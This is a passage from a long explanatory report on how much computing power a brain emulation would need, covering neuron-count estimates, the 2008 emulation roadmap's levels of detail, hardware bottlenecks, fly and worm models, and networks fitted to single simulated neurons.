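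In a 2015 blog post, the machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers estimated a much larger total, about 1e21 FLOP/s. He thought Kurzweil had left out most of what neurons do, and he likened a neuron with active dendrites to a small convolutional network, the kind of artificial network used to classify images. He called his estimate a lower bound because it ignored the work done by proteins and genes.

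Dettmers's total is high because of how much computation he assigned to each cell. He gave the brain only 10 trillion synapses, a tenth of the usual minimum, although his own figure of at least 5,000 for each neuron in the cerebrum implies ten times as many. He also placed almost all of the computation in the cerebellum, while crediting the cerebrum with almost all of the important functions. A few people are born without a cerebellum, and according to some reports, which other researchers dispute, their intelligence can be almost unaffected. If those reports are right, most of his 1e21 would represent activity that many mental tasks don't need.

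Dettmers was nevertheless right that a count could leave out processes nobody has recognised as important. Neuroscientists study what their instruments can measure, and some textbook claims have been badly wrong. For years neuroscientists repeated that the brain had ten glia for every neuron, until better counts showed a ratio of about one to one. Zador doubted that any major components remain undiscovered, because so much work has gone into looking for them. Jonas was less sure, because discoveries elsewhere in biology had repeatedly changed his view of how complicated living systems can be.

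These possible omissions are correlated. If synapses do something too complicated to simplify, dendrites probably do too. A long list of ways the estimate could be too low therefore doesn't make it almost certain that at least one of them is true.

Counting operations can also produce an estimate that is far too high. Carlsmith imagines someone applying the method to a V100 graphics processor without knowing how it works. The chip has about 2e10 transistors and runs at about 1e9 cycles per second. Assuming one FLOP per transistor per cycle, the investigator would estimate 2e19 FLOP/s, but the chip performs only about 1e14. The estimate would be about 200,000 times too high, even with correct counts of transistors and cycles, because many transistors must work together to perform one useful operation.

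Neurons might be like transistors in this respect. Markus Meister, who studies the retina, said that the brain uses huge numbers of neurons to represent a single variable, probably because one noisy cell can't represent it reliably. One analysis found that about ten variables could describe the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons. But no one has worked out how much this would reduce the estimate for the whole brain.

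The estimate therefore depends heavily on what the estimator assumes before looking at the evidence. Some experts start with a simple model that has had some success and want a strong reason to complicate it, while others start with the full complexity of the cell and want proof before leaving anything out. Larson argued for the most conservative estimate while the matter remains unsettled. Carlsmith replies that neuroscience can't yet supply the proof that the second group demands. He thinks a forecaster who has to bet now should ask which answer is more likely.

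A complete working model of a simple animal would give both sides evidence, since researchers could remove details one at a time and see when its behaviour broke down. The nematode *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. When Larson spoke to Carlsmith, no model captured even half of what the worm's nervous system does, and a lack of computing power did not seem to be the main obstacle.

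## Deciding how much biological detail to include

The three inputs to Carlsmith's synaptic budget together leave it uncertain by a factor of 10,000, but they describe the brain only at the level of neurons and synapses. If a working model must also represent the chemistry inside the cells, the estimate can rise by far more than that factor. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) estimates the increase at a series of levels of detail.

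### The levels in the 2008 roadmap

Sandberg and Bostrom wrote their roadmap after a 2007 workshop in Oxford, where John Fiala proposed a scale of levels of detail. Their adapted version has eleven levels. For eight of them, they estimated how many items a program would have to track, how many FLOP it would need to update one item, and how many times per second it would update each item. Multiplying the three gives roughly the total FLOP per second.

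| Level | What the model tracks | Items | FLOP per update | Updates per second | Total FLOP/s | Memory (terabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 1e13 | 1 | 100 | 1e15 | 50 |
| 4 | Individual neurons and their spikes | 1e15 | 10 | 1,000 | 1e18 | 8,000 |
| 5 | Ion channels and currents in compartments | 1e15 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1e22 | 10,000 |
| 6 | Concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters | 1e18 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1e25 | 1e6 |
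| 7 | Concentrations of proteins, gene expression | 1e19 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1e26 | 1e7 |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | 1e20 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1e27 | 1e8 |
| 9 | Where in the cell the complexes are | 1e21 | 1,000 | 1e6 | 1e30 | 1e9 |
| 10 | Single molecules | 1e25 | 1,000 | 1e15 | 1e43 | 3e14 |

Levels 1 and 2 treat whole brain regions or mental functions as units, and level 11 includes quantum effects. The roadmap has no FLOP/s figure for these three levels.

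Zanichelli and colleagues quote the roadmap's range as 1e15 to 1e30 FLOP/s, which leaves out level 10. Few people would propose running a brain at that level. Simulations of individual atoms usually cover picoseconds or nanoseconds, and at most a few microseconds, while an ion channel can take milliseconds or longer to open or close. They are more useful for learning how a channel behaves so that a simpler model can reproduce it.

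The figures are rough even as orders of magnitude. For the spiking network, 1e15 connections, each using 10 FLOP per update and updated 1,000 times a second, would need 1e19 FLOP/s, ten times the published total. Sandberg and Bostrom may have meant one FLOP per connection, or they may have made an error.

Estimates can differ widely even within one level of detail. Level 5 assumes 1e15 compartments, which is 10,000 per neuron or about one per synapse, and each needs 1e7 FLOP/s. A modeller could instead give each neuron five compartments and use Izhikevich's count of 1.2 million FLOP/s for a Hodgkin-Huxley compartment. The neurons of a whole brain would then need 6e17 FLOP/s, not counting synapses. Both are compartment models of the brain's electrical activity, but the first needs about 17,000 times as much computation, because it has 2,000 times as many compartments and each needs about eight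 times as many FLOP/s.

Sandberg and Bostrom also report an informal poll of the workshop's participants on which level an emulation would need. The consensus was between levels 4 and 6, or 1e18 to 1e25 FLOP/s. Two participants hoped that a higher-level model that needed less computing power would be enough. Two others thought that early emulations might need some elements from levels 8 and 9, although mature ones could run mostly at levels 4 and 5 once researchers understood the basics. Fiala thought that capturing what is specific to one person's brain would take at least level 4, and others said at least level 5.

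The roadmap's acknowledgements list only thirteen participants by name, and they had to answer from judgement because nobody had emulated a brain at any level. Later work has nevertheless relied on the poll. AI Impacts (2015) used it to identify 1e18, 1e22 and 1e25 as the roadmap's most plausible estimates. A forecasting model from the Future of Humanity Institute, where Sandberg and Bostrom worked, samples the required level from a distribution centred near detailed electrophysiology, also based on the workshop's consensus.

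### Counting operations for simple and detailed neurons

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate the computing power for two models typical of current work, rather than choosing one level of detail. They use a method that Skocik and Long published in 2014, which counts the arithmetic operations needed to advance the equations for one neuron or synapse and then scales up by the number of neurons and synapses in the brain.

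The simpler of the two models has integrate-and-fire neurons, and synapses whose effect rises and fades along a fixed curve. The more detailed one has Hodgkin-Huxley neurons with five compartments each. Its synapses can also weaken temporarily, because spikes use up resources that then recover. Five compartments may be enough to capture the main interactions between the dendrites and the cell body, though some researchers think hundreds could be needed. Neither model includes glia, neuromodulators or lasting changes in synaptic strength, so an emulation based on either could not form new long-term memories.

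For a mouse, the extra detail raises the computing power needed per neuron about thirteenfold, from 0.3 million to 4 million FLOP/s, but only doubles the memory, from 15 to 30 kilobytes.

*A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Schons's companion to the 2025 report, gives wider ranges meant to cover all species: 1 to 10 million operations a second and 1 to 100 kilobytes for each neuron with its synapses. Multiplying these by the number of neurons gives a rough total for each animal.

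| Animal | Neurons | Operations per second | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nematode worm | 300 | 3e8 to 3e9 | 0.3 to 30 megabytes |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | 1.4e11 to 1.4e12 | 0.14 to 14 gigabytes |
| Mouse | 70 million | 7e13 to 7e14 | 0.07 to 7 terabytes |
| Human | 100 billion | 1e17 to 1e18 | 0.1 to 10 petabytes |

The totals for the worm and the fly are probably too high, because a worm has only about 17 chemical synapses per neuron (around 5,000 in total) and a fly has a few hundred per neuron, whereas a mammalian neuron typically has thousands. Still, the table agrees with Zanichelli and colleagues, who say that a single modern graphics processor (GPU) can run a worm or fly model, a mouse model needs a fairly small cluster of GPUs, and a human brain model needs one of the largest clusters in existence. Their example of such a cluster is xAI's Colossus, whose 100,000 GPUs have a theoretical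 peak of over 1e20 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision.

That peak is a hundred times the table's highest figure for a human, mainly because synapses need far more updates when the program runs them on time steps. With steps of 0.1 milliseconds, 1e14 to 1e15 synapses need 1e18 to 1e19 updates a second, and each update takes several FLOP. The figures for a single mouse neuron can't include synapses updated in this way, because 1,000 synapses would need 10 million updates a second, more than the 4 million FLOP/s for the entire cell. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that updating synapses only when spikes arrive reduces the total for a whole brain by several orders of magnitude, even if the Hodgkin-Huxley neurons still run on time steps. The reduction is smaller in dense networks with high firing rates, where keeping track of the spikes itself takes a lot of computation.

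### When memory and communication run out first

In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom expected that large computers would soon store a model of every neuron in the brain, and that running it in real time would be harder. Since then processors have improved much faster than memory. In 2004 the Earth Simulator, a Japanese supercomputer, ran at 4.1e13 FLOP/s and had 10 terabytes of memory. El Capitan, an American machine that Zanichelli and colleagues use for comparison, is 42,400 times as fast, at 1.74e18 FLOP/s, but has only 540 times as much memory, at 5.4 petabytes.

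El Capitan could therefore supply the 1e18 FLOP/s that the roadmap gives for a spiking network, but would have only about two-thirds of the 8 petabytes of memory required. Too little speed only slows a simulation, whereas a model that doesn't fit in memory can't run at all unless the program keeps reloading or recalculating parts of it. For the very detailed neurons of level 5, the tighter limit is arithmetic rather than memory, because El Capitan would have more than half of the 10 petabytes required but less than a five-thousandth of the FLOP/s.

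The mouse estimates show the same effect on a smaller scale. A single GPU of the latest generation can perform the roughly 1e14 FLOP/s needed for a whole mouse brain, but it has at most 288 gigabytes of memory, and the model needs 1 to 2 terabytes. The model would therefore need four to seven GPUs, mostly for their memory.

Moving data is a separate problem from storing it. To update a synapse, a processor has to fetch the synapse's stored values, do a few operations on them and write the results back, so it can easily spend more time waiting for data than calculating. Every two years, peak processor speed has roughly tripled, while the data rate of memory has grown 1.6-fold and the capacity of the links between chips 1.4-fold. Over ten years, these rates compound to about 240-fold, 10-fold and 5-fold. In 2020 Cremonesi and colleagues analysed several kinds of neuron simulation, from point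 neurons to multi-compartment cells, and found that the main bottlenecks for every kind were memory speed and the delay in communication between processors.

Andregg (2023), in *How Much Compute is Needed to Run a Human Brain Emulation?*, treats memory, links and processors as separate requirements, and argues that estimates often overlook communication. He puts the price of networking equipment at $10 for each gigabit per second. Suppose that every synapse receives one spike a second, and that each spike crosses a link as a separate five-byte message, long enough to identify one of 100 billion neurons. For 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, the traffic would be 4 million to 40 million gigabits a second, and the equipment would cost $40 million to $400 million. A well-designed program would create far less traffic, because it would send a spike only once to each processor and copy it there. Delay is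 harder to reduce by spending money. If the simulation advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, the processors may have to exchange spikes up to 10,000 times for every simulated second, and all of them must wait for the slowest message.

### What a human-scale simulation shows

A 2024 simulation by Lu and colleagues gives some idea of how large these losses are. They ran a simple model at roughly the scale of the human brain on about 14,000 GPUs. According to Schons, simulating one second took 120 seconds because the links between the GPUs limited the simulation's speed.

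Dividing the machine's capacity by the number of neurons gives an implied computing requirement for each neuron. If, for illustration, each GPU had a peak speed of 1e13 FLOP/s and worked at that peak throughout, the machine could have done 1.4e17 × 120 = 1.7e19 FLOP for each simulated second, or about 170 million for each of 100 billion neurons. This is 17 to 170 times Schons's own range of 1 to 10 million. But GPUs that are waiting for messages aren't working at their peak, so the larger number mostly reflects idle hardware. Estimating a brain's computing requirement from the size of the machine that simulated it wrongly counts this idle capacity as computation the model needs. It is also a mistake to assume that a machine with enough peak FLOP/s will run the model in real time.

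Neuron counts can also be misleading. Hala Point, a computer at Sandia National Laboratories whose chips compute with spikes, has capacity for 1.15 billion neurons, more than sixteen times as many as a mouse has. But it has room for only 128 billion synapses, about 111 per neuron.

A simulation with the right number of neurons and synapses could still lack everything that makes a brain useful if they are wired wrongly, and nobody knows how a human brain is wired. The largest piece that researchers have imaged finely enough to see synapses is about a cubic millimetre of cortex, less than a millionth of the brain. They have fully checked the shapes of only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Researchers building a human-scale model therefore have to fill in nearly all the connections using a general rule. Zanichelli and colleagues describe such simulations as tests of feasibility.

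Sandberg and Bostrom's success criteria help separate activity from function. Their third criterion requires only activity typical of the species, such as the slow waves of deep sleep or the patterns of an awake brain. The fourth requires the full range of human behaviour and the ability to learn. A network with generic wiring might meet the third if its neurons fired at normal rates and in normal rhythms, but its connections would hold no vocabulary, no memories and no skill at seeing or moving. To use it as evidence that 1e17 or 1e18 FLOP/s is enough for what a brain does, someone would have to show it performing some of the brain's functions, such as seeing or remembering.

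### Testing whether a level is sufficient

Whether any of these levels is sufficient depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which means that small, fast events affect large, slow ones only in simple ways. Physicists can predict how a laser's light grows and fades without following each atom because lasers have this separation, but they can't do the same for turbulent fluids, where small eddies keep changing the large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom think the brain might have scale separation at the synapse, where a simple rule for how the synapse affects signals could replace its chemistry. Another possibility is tracking concentrations instead of single molecules. They conclude that emulating a whole brain is infeasible if it lacks scale separation at every level.

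There is some evidence that small events can have large effects. In 2008 Houweling and Brecht showed that stimulating a single neuron can influence an animal's decision about what it senses. Networks of as few as three neurons can also behave chaotically, so that tiny initial differences grow until two runs look nothing alike. If a brain behaves this way, no model could match it spike for spike for long. Sandberg and Bostrom reply that brains work despite being noisy. They suggest that a model's errors need only be smaller than the brain's own noise, because the model's activity would then be indistinguishable from something the original might have done.

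Sandberg and Bostrom recommend the most direct test, which is to build a model at the finest possible level, remove details one kind at a time, and see when its behaviour changes. Early emulations might need more detail than later ones, because nobody can safely leave out a process before learning that it doesn't matter. The first model would be difficult to build. A detailed simulation that behaves wrongly may be missing a process or may have the wrong values for the processes it includes, and adding more detail adds more values to get wrong.

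Researchers also disagree on what counts as behaving correctly. In one benchmark, ZAPBench, a model must predict 30 seconds of activity in more than 70,000 neurons of a larval zebrafish from the previous 10 seconds. A model could do well by learning statistical patterns, without containing any of the fish's mechanisms. In 2023 Zador and colleagues proposed an "embodied Turing test", which a virtual animal passes if its behaviour is indistinguishable from that of the real one. Lifelike behaviour is also weak evidence that a model contains the animal's mechanisms. Vaxenburg and colleagues trained an artificial neural network to control a detailed virtual fly, which reproduced real walking and flight, including sudden turns, although the network was not a model of the fly's brain. If someone connects a brain model to a virtual body of this kind, lifelike movement may come from the body's own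 controller rather than the brain model.

A model with the wrong mechanisms can match recorded behaviour more easily than it can match the effects of an intervention. If silencing a particular neuron in the model has the same effect as silencing it in the animal, the model probably captures part of what that neuron does. Flies are well suited to such tests because researchers have genetic tools for switching chosen types of cell on and off.

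### Whole-brain models of the fly

In 2024 Shiu and colleagues built a model of the fruit fly's brain from its connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. It has more than 127,000 integrate-and-fire neurons and over 50 million synaptic connections. The number of synapses between two neurons sets the strength of their connection, and the neurotransmitter that the sending neuron is predicted to release determines whether the connection excites or inhibits.

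The team had to fit only one number, the strength of a single synapse, which they assumed was the same everywhere. They adjusted it until activating the model's sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second drove one motor neuron to about 80% of its maximum firing rate. That neuron helps extend the proboscis, which the fly uses to feed. They took the other electrical properties from earlier studies and used the same values for every cell.

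Shiu and colleagues then tested the model on feeding and antennal grooming. They compared its activity with recordings from real flies, silenced neurons in both the model and the flies, and used light to activate neurons that were sufficient for a behaviour according to the model. Of the model's 164 predictions, 91% were correct. The model also predicted that a little-studied group of taste neurons inhibits feeding. Another team later used it to find two circuits that make a walking fly stop.

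This is good evidence that level 4 is enough for some purposes, and it conflicts with an argument made a few years earlier. In *The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"*, Collins (2018) argued that emulating an insect would require both accurate wiring and neurons with realistic dendrites. He had some support for this in single cells, since a multi-compartment model of one fly motor neuron had correctly predicted where on the cell certain currents arise. But the largest simulation he cited, by Huang and colleagues, used simple integrate-and-fire neurons. It included more than 20,000 fly neurons, with connections estimated from how close the cells lay to one another. It was less prone to runaway activity than a version with random wiring, and its neurons fired in more varied patterns. This result supports the importance of wiring but provides little evidence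 about whether realistic dendrites are needed.

Higuchi and colleagues later used the same partial data with Hodgkin-Huxley neurons. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, neither early model could predict much about specific neurons or circuits, because both lacked a complete connectome. The later model, with simple neurons and complete wiring, did much better. The teams tested their models differently, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that better wiring data improved the predictions more than extra detail within each cell would have.

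Shiu and colleagues tested their model on only two well-studied circuits, each of which turns a sensation into a movement. In the model, a neuron stays silent until a signal reaches it, whereas many neurons in a living brain are active all the time. No one has yet simulated a whole fly brain with every neuron active at its natural resting level. The model also leaves out gap junctions, treats dopamine and serotonin as ordinary excitation, and can't learn, so it can't show whether simple neurons would be enough for a fly's courtship or memory. Shiu co-wrote the 2025 report that describes these results and discloses in it that he owns shares in Eon Systems, a brain-emulation company.

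### Detailed models of the worm

Modellers of the nematode *C. elegans* have mostly added detail instead. The OpenWorm project, begun in 2011, aims to simulate everything from the worm's ion channels to its body movements. Its builders had electrical measurements for only a small share of the channels and had to infer others from related channels in different animals. Signals in the simulation run from the neurons to the muscles but not back, and the virtual worm is capable of only basic crawling.

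BAAIWorm, published by Zhao and colleagues in 2024, simulates a worm's neurons with feedback from its body and surroundings. It includes 136 of the worm's roughly 300 neurons, each divided into compartments less than two thousandths of a millimetre long, with 14 types of ion channel. The simulated worm moves in a realistic zigzag towards a chemical that attracts it. When the team removed the neurons' branches or the connections between neurons, the network's activity broke down and the worm could no longer move forward properly.

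The experiment shows that this model needs its branches and connections, but it can't show how much detail an emulation of a worm needs. Zhao and colleagues compared only five model neurons with direct electrical recordings, and inferred the properties of the rest by grouping them with similar cells. They also optimised the properties of the synapses to make the network reproduce activity recorded from real worms. The network's close match to that activity (a mean squared error of 0.076 between its correlations and the worms') is therefore partly a result of the fitting. Different sets of values can often produce the same output, so a model fitted this way may have the wrong ones.

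The worm's wiring seems to tolerate some error. As many as 40% to 50% of synaptic connections can differ between genetically identical worms of the same age, although the animals behave in much the same way. Other features matter more than one would expect from a wiring diagram. In 2023 Randi and colleagues activated neurons in the worm's head one at a time and measured how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often travelled differently from what the wiring predicted, partly because neurons also release neuropeptides, which can affect cells without a synapse. The worm's genome encodes more than 300 of these molecules, and some act within seconds. Zanichelli and colleagues know of no worm simulation that includes them.

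If human brains also depend on such signals, an emulation would need part of level 6, but this wouldn't necessarily raise the requirement to 1e25 FLOP/s. That figure assumes 100 substances in each of 1e16 compartments, all updated 10,000 times a second. Sandberg and Bostrom note that an emulation could use different levels of detail for different parts of the system. A program that tracked 300 neuropeptides around each of 100 billion neurons, updating each one ten times a second at 1,000 FLOP per update, would need 3e17 FLOP/s, about thirty million times less than the full level 6 model. Whether this would work depends on how quickly and how locally the substances act, which researchers have measured for only a few of them.

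## Fitting a network to a single neuron

A black-box estimate avoids having to decide which biological details matter. The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose the inputs and outputs (for example, the spikes that reach a cell's synapses and the spikes it sends out) and the time step for comparing them.
2. Collect many examples of inputs paired with the outputs they produced.
3. Set a target for how well a model must predict the outputs for inputs it has not seen before.
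4. Fit models of different kinds and sizes, and find the smallest one that meets the target.
5. Count the operations this model performs per second.
6. Multiply by the number of neurons in the brain.

The method needs no theory of how neurons work, but researchers must still choose the time step, the target and the kinds of model to try. The search for the smallest model has proved the weakest step. In the best-known case, later researchers reduced the number of parameters by a factor of about 1,700 without losing accuracy.

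### A seven-layer network for one cell

That case comes from Beniaguev, Segev and London's 2020 preprint *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, which *Neuron* published in revised form in 2021. They wanted to predict the output of a layer 5 pyramidal cell, a large neuron from the deeper part of the cortex. Their examples came from Hay and colleagues' 2011 compartment model of a cell from the part of a rat's cortex that processes touch. The model has 12 kinds of ion channel in the dendrites. Beniaguev and colleagues sent random spikes to synapses all over the model's dendrites and recorded the voltage at the cell body and the output spikes every millisecond.

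Ordinary networks, in which every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next, did not fit the neuron well even after a thorough search. A temporal convolutional network with seven layers of 128 units, or channels, did. Each unit combines a stretch of recent activity from the layer below, using the same weights at every time step.

The network explained 94.6% of the variance in the cell's voltage. Its spike predictions had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.9911, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. AUC is the probability that the network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen millisecond with a spike than to one without.

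Because spikes are rare, a model with an AUC above 0.99 can still predict more false spikes than real ones. Suppose a cell fires once a second, so each second has one millisecond with a spike and 999 without. A model that wrongly marks 1% of the empty milliseconds would predict about ten false spikes for every real one.

Carlsmith calculated how much computation the network needs, and the lead author told him the count looked about right. In the first layer, each of the 128 channels combines 35 milliseconds of history from 1,278 synaptic inputs. This takes 1,278 × 35 × 128, or about 5.7 million, multiply-adds (one multiplication and one addition each). The other six layers take 6 × 128 × 35 × 128, or about 3.4 million. The total is about 9.2 million per millisecond, which Carlsmith rounds to 10 million. At two FLOP per multiply-add and a thousand milliseconds per second, one neuron needs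 about 2e10 FLOP/s, and 1e11 neurons need about 2e21.

The last multiplication treats every neuron in the brain as a large pyramidal cell. The cortex has only about 16 billion neurons (Azevedo et al., 2009). If only those needed such a network, and all the others needed very little, the total would be about 3e20.

Multiplying the FLOP/s for a simple neuron by the number of units in the network would greatly underestimate the computation. The network has seven layers of 128 units, or 896 in total, and ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, a research summary from the Jerusalem brain institute where the team worked, gives the result as 600 to 900 artificial "point neurons" for each real one. But each unit in the first layer computes a weighted sum of nearly 45,000 numbers every millisecond, because its inputs cover 35 milliseconds of history for every synapse.

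### Why the cell was hard to predict

Beniaguev and colleagues traced most of the difficulty to NMDA receptors. Many of the cortex's excitatory synapses use AMPA receptors, which open when the neurotransmitter glutamate binds to them. NMDA receptors respond to glutamate too, but they pass much more current if the voltage around them is already raised. The effect of a spike at one synapse therefore depends on activity at neighbouring synapses. NMDA currents also last longer, fading over about 70 milliseconds in the simulation, compared with 3 for AMPA.

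When the team removed the NMDA currents from the simulated cell, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units was enough, reaching an AUC of 0.9913 and explaining 95.0% of the variance in voltage. The dendrites still had their other ion channels, so those channels alone had not made seven layers necessary.

However, a network with fewer layers does not necessarily need much less computation. Most of the multiply-adds in the seven-layer network are in its first layer, which processes the input from all the synapses. A single layer of 128 units covering the same 35 milliseconds of input would still need 5.7 million multiply-adds per millisecond, or more than 1e21 FLOP/s for the whole brain. The experiment is therefore better evidence about what makes the cell's behaviour complicated than about how much computing power is needed to reproduce it.

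A single dendritic branch can be easy to predict even when it has NMDA receptors. The team needed only four hidden units to model a branch with nine NMDA synapses. Their small network also correctly predicted how the cell would respond when the synapses fired in sequence along the branch, a pattern very different from the random one used in training.

### The data came from a simulation

All the examples came from Hay's model, not from a living neuron. The fitted network therefore leaves out anything important that the model leaves out, and has to reproduce any unnecessary complications in it. Druckmann did not think it obvious that compartment models like this capture what a neuron does.

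A simulation avoids the measurement problem that De Schutter described, because researchers know every synaptic input exactly, but those inputs are artificial. Beniaguev and colleagues spread synapses evenly over the dendrites and drove them with random spikes whose rates varied over time. Some dendritic effects are strongest when nearby synapses are active together, so the cell might be harder to predict in a brain where this happens often than it is under random input. But if real inputs are more regular, a smaller network might be enough.

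Simple models have sometimes done much better on simulated cells than on real ones. In 2005, Brette and Gerstner's integrate-and-fire model with an added exponential term correctly predicted 96% of the spikes of a detailed simulated neuron to within two milliseconds. In a 2009 comparison by Gerstner and Naud, a similar model with a moving threshold predicted 59.6% of the spikes of a real pyramidal cell and 81.6% of those of an inhibitory neuron. The experiments used different inputs, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to the simulation, but it gives reason to doubt that a model that fits a simulated cell well will fit a living one equally well.

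Human neurons may also be harder to predict than rat neurons. In *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues trained networks of a fixed size on different simulated cells and took a worse fit to mean a more complex cell. According to PsyPost's *The secret to human cognition might lie in the complex computing power*, they compared 12 human and 12 rat pyramidal cells. The human cells were harder to fit, especially those from the upper layers of the cortex. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* attributes this to their larger, more complicated dendrites and to NMDA receptors that respond more steeply to voltage.

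A figure based on a rat cell could therefore be too low for a human brain. But a fixed network's score measures how hard a cell is for that type of network to fit, and another type might fit the same cell much more easily.

### An upper bound that depends on the search

Beniaguev and colleagues describe the size of their network as an upper bound. A much smaller network might perform as well, but training may have failed to find it, and they tried only two types of network. They thought further searching would probably find simpler models, and released their data so that others could try.

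One of their experiments shows how loose such a bound can be. To test the method, they fitted a network to an integrate-and-fire neuron with 100 synapses. A single hidden unit, given the last 80 milliseconds of input, predicted the neuron's spikes with an AUC of 0.9971. It performs 100 × 80 = 8,000 multiply-adds every millisecond, or 1.6e7 FLOP/s. An integrate-and-fire neuron needs only 5,000 to 13,000 FLOP/s by Izhikevich's count, so the fitted network uses at least 1,200 times as much computation. It needs more because it adds up the last 80 milliseconds of input again at every step, whereas the neuron keeps a running total in its voltage.

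The same waste affects the seven-layer network. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) largely removes it with a model called the ELM neuron. This model stores its recent history in about 20 memory units, each of which fades at its own rate, so it never has to reprocess old inputs. Every millisecond, it passes the new inputs and the faded memories through a small network with one hidden layer and uses the result to update the memories.

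Spieler and colleagues took an AUC of 0.991 as the standard for a good fit. On the data that Beniaguev and colleagues had released, an ELM neuron reached this standard with about 53,000 parameters, while an LSTM, an older type of network that also has a memory, needed 266,000.

They then made the ELM neuron smaller by summing the inputs on each stretch of dendrite before passing them to the hidden layer. This version, Branch-ELM, needed 8,104 parameters, and one with only 5,329 still scored above 0.991. A plain sum within each branch therefore seems nearly enough, which fits Amodei's argument that a dendrite's tree shape limits how much computation it adds.

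All these models run in steps of one millisecond and use each parameter about once per step. Each whole-brain total in the table is the model's parameter count times two FLOP per parameter per millisecond, times 1e11 neurons. This leaves out some smaller operations, such as reducing the effect of each spike over time.

| Model fitted to the simulated cell | Parameters | AUC for spikes | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for the brain |
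|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-layer convolutional network | 9.2 million | 0.9911 | 1.8e10 | 1.8e21 |
| LSTM | 266,000 | about 0.991 | 5e8 | 5e19 |
| ELM neuron | 53,000 | about 0.991 | 1.1e8 | 1.1e19 |
| Branch-ELM | 8,104 | above 0.991 | 1.6e7 | 1.6e18 |
| Smaller Branch-ELM | 5,329 | 0.9915 | 1.1e7 | 1.1e18 |
| Simplest ELM, with one memory unit | 1,286 | 0.9255 | 2.6e6 | 2.6e17 |
| Integrate-and-fire | 1,280 | 0.9117 | 2.6e6 | 2.6e17 |

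For the same cell, data and accuracy, the estimate for the brain falls from about 2e21 to about 1e18 FLOP/s. The original figure was so high mainly because a convolutional network is poorly suited to modelling a cell that has a memory.

Even the estimate of 1e18 FLOP/s includes a lot of unnecessary arithmetic. The table's total for integrate-and-fire neurons is at least 200 times what Izhikevich's count gives, because it includes multiplying all 1,278 inputs by their weights every millisecond, although most of the inputs are zero. In the smaller Branch-ELM, 2,925 of the 5,329 parameters are synaptic weights (45 branches with 65 synapses each). If the program used those weights only when a spike arrived, the other 2,404 parameters would need about 5e17 FLOP/s for the whole brain, which is about five times Carlsmith's upper limit for firing decisions. The synaptic events would need additional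 computation.

However, Branch-ELM is small partly because it uses knowledge of the cell. Neighbouring inputs in the data usually belong to neighbouring synapses on the same dendrite, and Spieler and colleagues used this order to form the branches. When they ignored the order, the predictions got worse. The smallest models in the table therefore rely on some information about the cell's shape, and the 53,000-parameter version is a fairer measure of what the method can achieve without it.

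A shorter time step can raise the estimate. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* describes a convolutional network for a simulated neuron with 2,200 synapses. The network has only four layers, since the original network had performed almost as well with four as with seven. But it works in steps of 0.2 milliseconds and has 31 million parameters. Using each parameter 5,000 times a second would take about 3e11 FLOP/s per neuron, or 3e22 for the brain, which is seventeen times the original estimate.

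### Faster substitutes from 2025 and 2026

More recent work aims to replace slow simulations rather than find the smallest possible network. *NOBLE* (2025) describes one network that reproduces 50 simulated versions of an inhibitory neuron and predicts 10 versions left out of its training. It runs 4,200 times faster than the program that produced the data. *Capturing Membrane Dynamics and Spike Timing of Human Neurons at Scale* (2026) extends the approach from one neuron to a whole cell type. The network in *Conditional Flow Matching for Single-Neuron Electrophysiology* (2026) predicts a range of possible voltages instead of a single one, because real cells vary in how they respond.

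These networks don't give a better estimate for the brain. *NOBLE* predicts how a cell responds when an experimenter injects current into the cell body, so it skips the dendrites' processing of a thousand or more inputs, the part that made the pyramidal cell hard to fit. The 4,200-fold speed-up depends on the hardware and on how slow the original simulation was, so it can't be converted directly into FLOP. Both *NOBLE* and the flow-matching network learned from simulated cells, as the earlier models did.

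It is also unclear how well substitutes like these would work together. A small error in predicting one isolated cell could average out or grow when billions of copies send spikes to each other. *Conditional Flow Matching for Single-Neuron Electrophysiology* lists the step from single cells to interacting populations as future work.

### Predicting a cell and computing as much as its predictor

Beniaguev and colleagues concluded that a cortical neuron is a sophisticated computing unit. They suggested that, under certain assumptions, the size of the network needed to imitate it could be an index of its computing power. If that is right, the brain may do far more useful computation than simple neuron models imply.

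Carlsmith rejects the inference because needing a certain machine to predict something doesn't mean that the thing can do whatever the machine can do. In his example, forecasters may need a supercomputer to predict a hurricane's path, but nobody could use the hurricane to do a company's accounts. The integrate-and-fire experiment supports his point, since the fitted network used over a thousand times as much computation as the neuron.

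A neuron also can't learn as freely as the network that imitates it. As Beniaguev and colleagues note, learning in the cell would change only the strengths of its synapses, which correspond to the network's inputs. The weights in the hidden layers describe fixed properties of the cell. Training the network on a new task can change all 9.2 million weights, but the simulated neuron has only 1,278 inputs to adjust. The cell can therefore do only a small part of what a seven-layer network could learn to do.

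Beniaguev and colleagues proposed an experiment that could help settle the matter. They would use the fitted network to work out how to teach the neuron a task that a seven-layer network can learn, such as recognising handwritten digits or a sequence of sounds, then test whether the neuron could do it. Carlsmith agrees that finding neurons able to perform useful tasks thought to need very large networks would be very strong evidence that simple models underestimate them. Christiano was very sceptical that a single cortical neuron could classify digits. Even if one could, the result would support a figure like 2e10 FLOP/s only if much smaller networks failed at the task, but small networks can recognise digits quite well.

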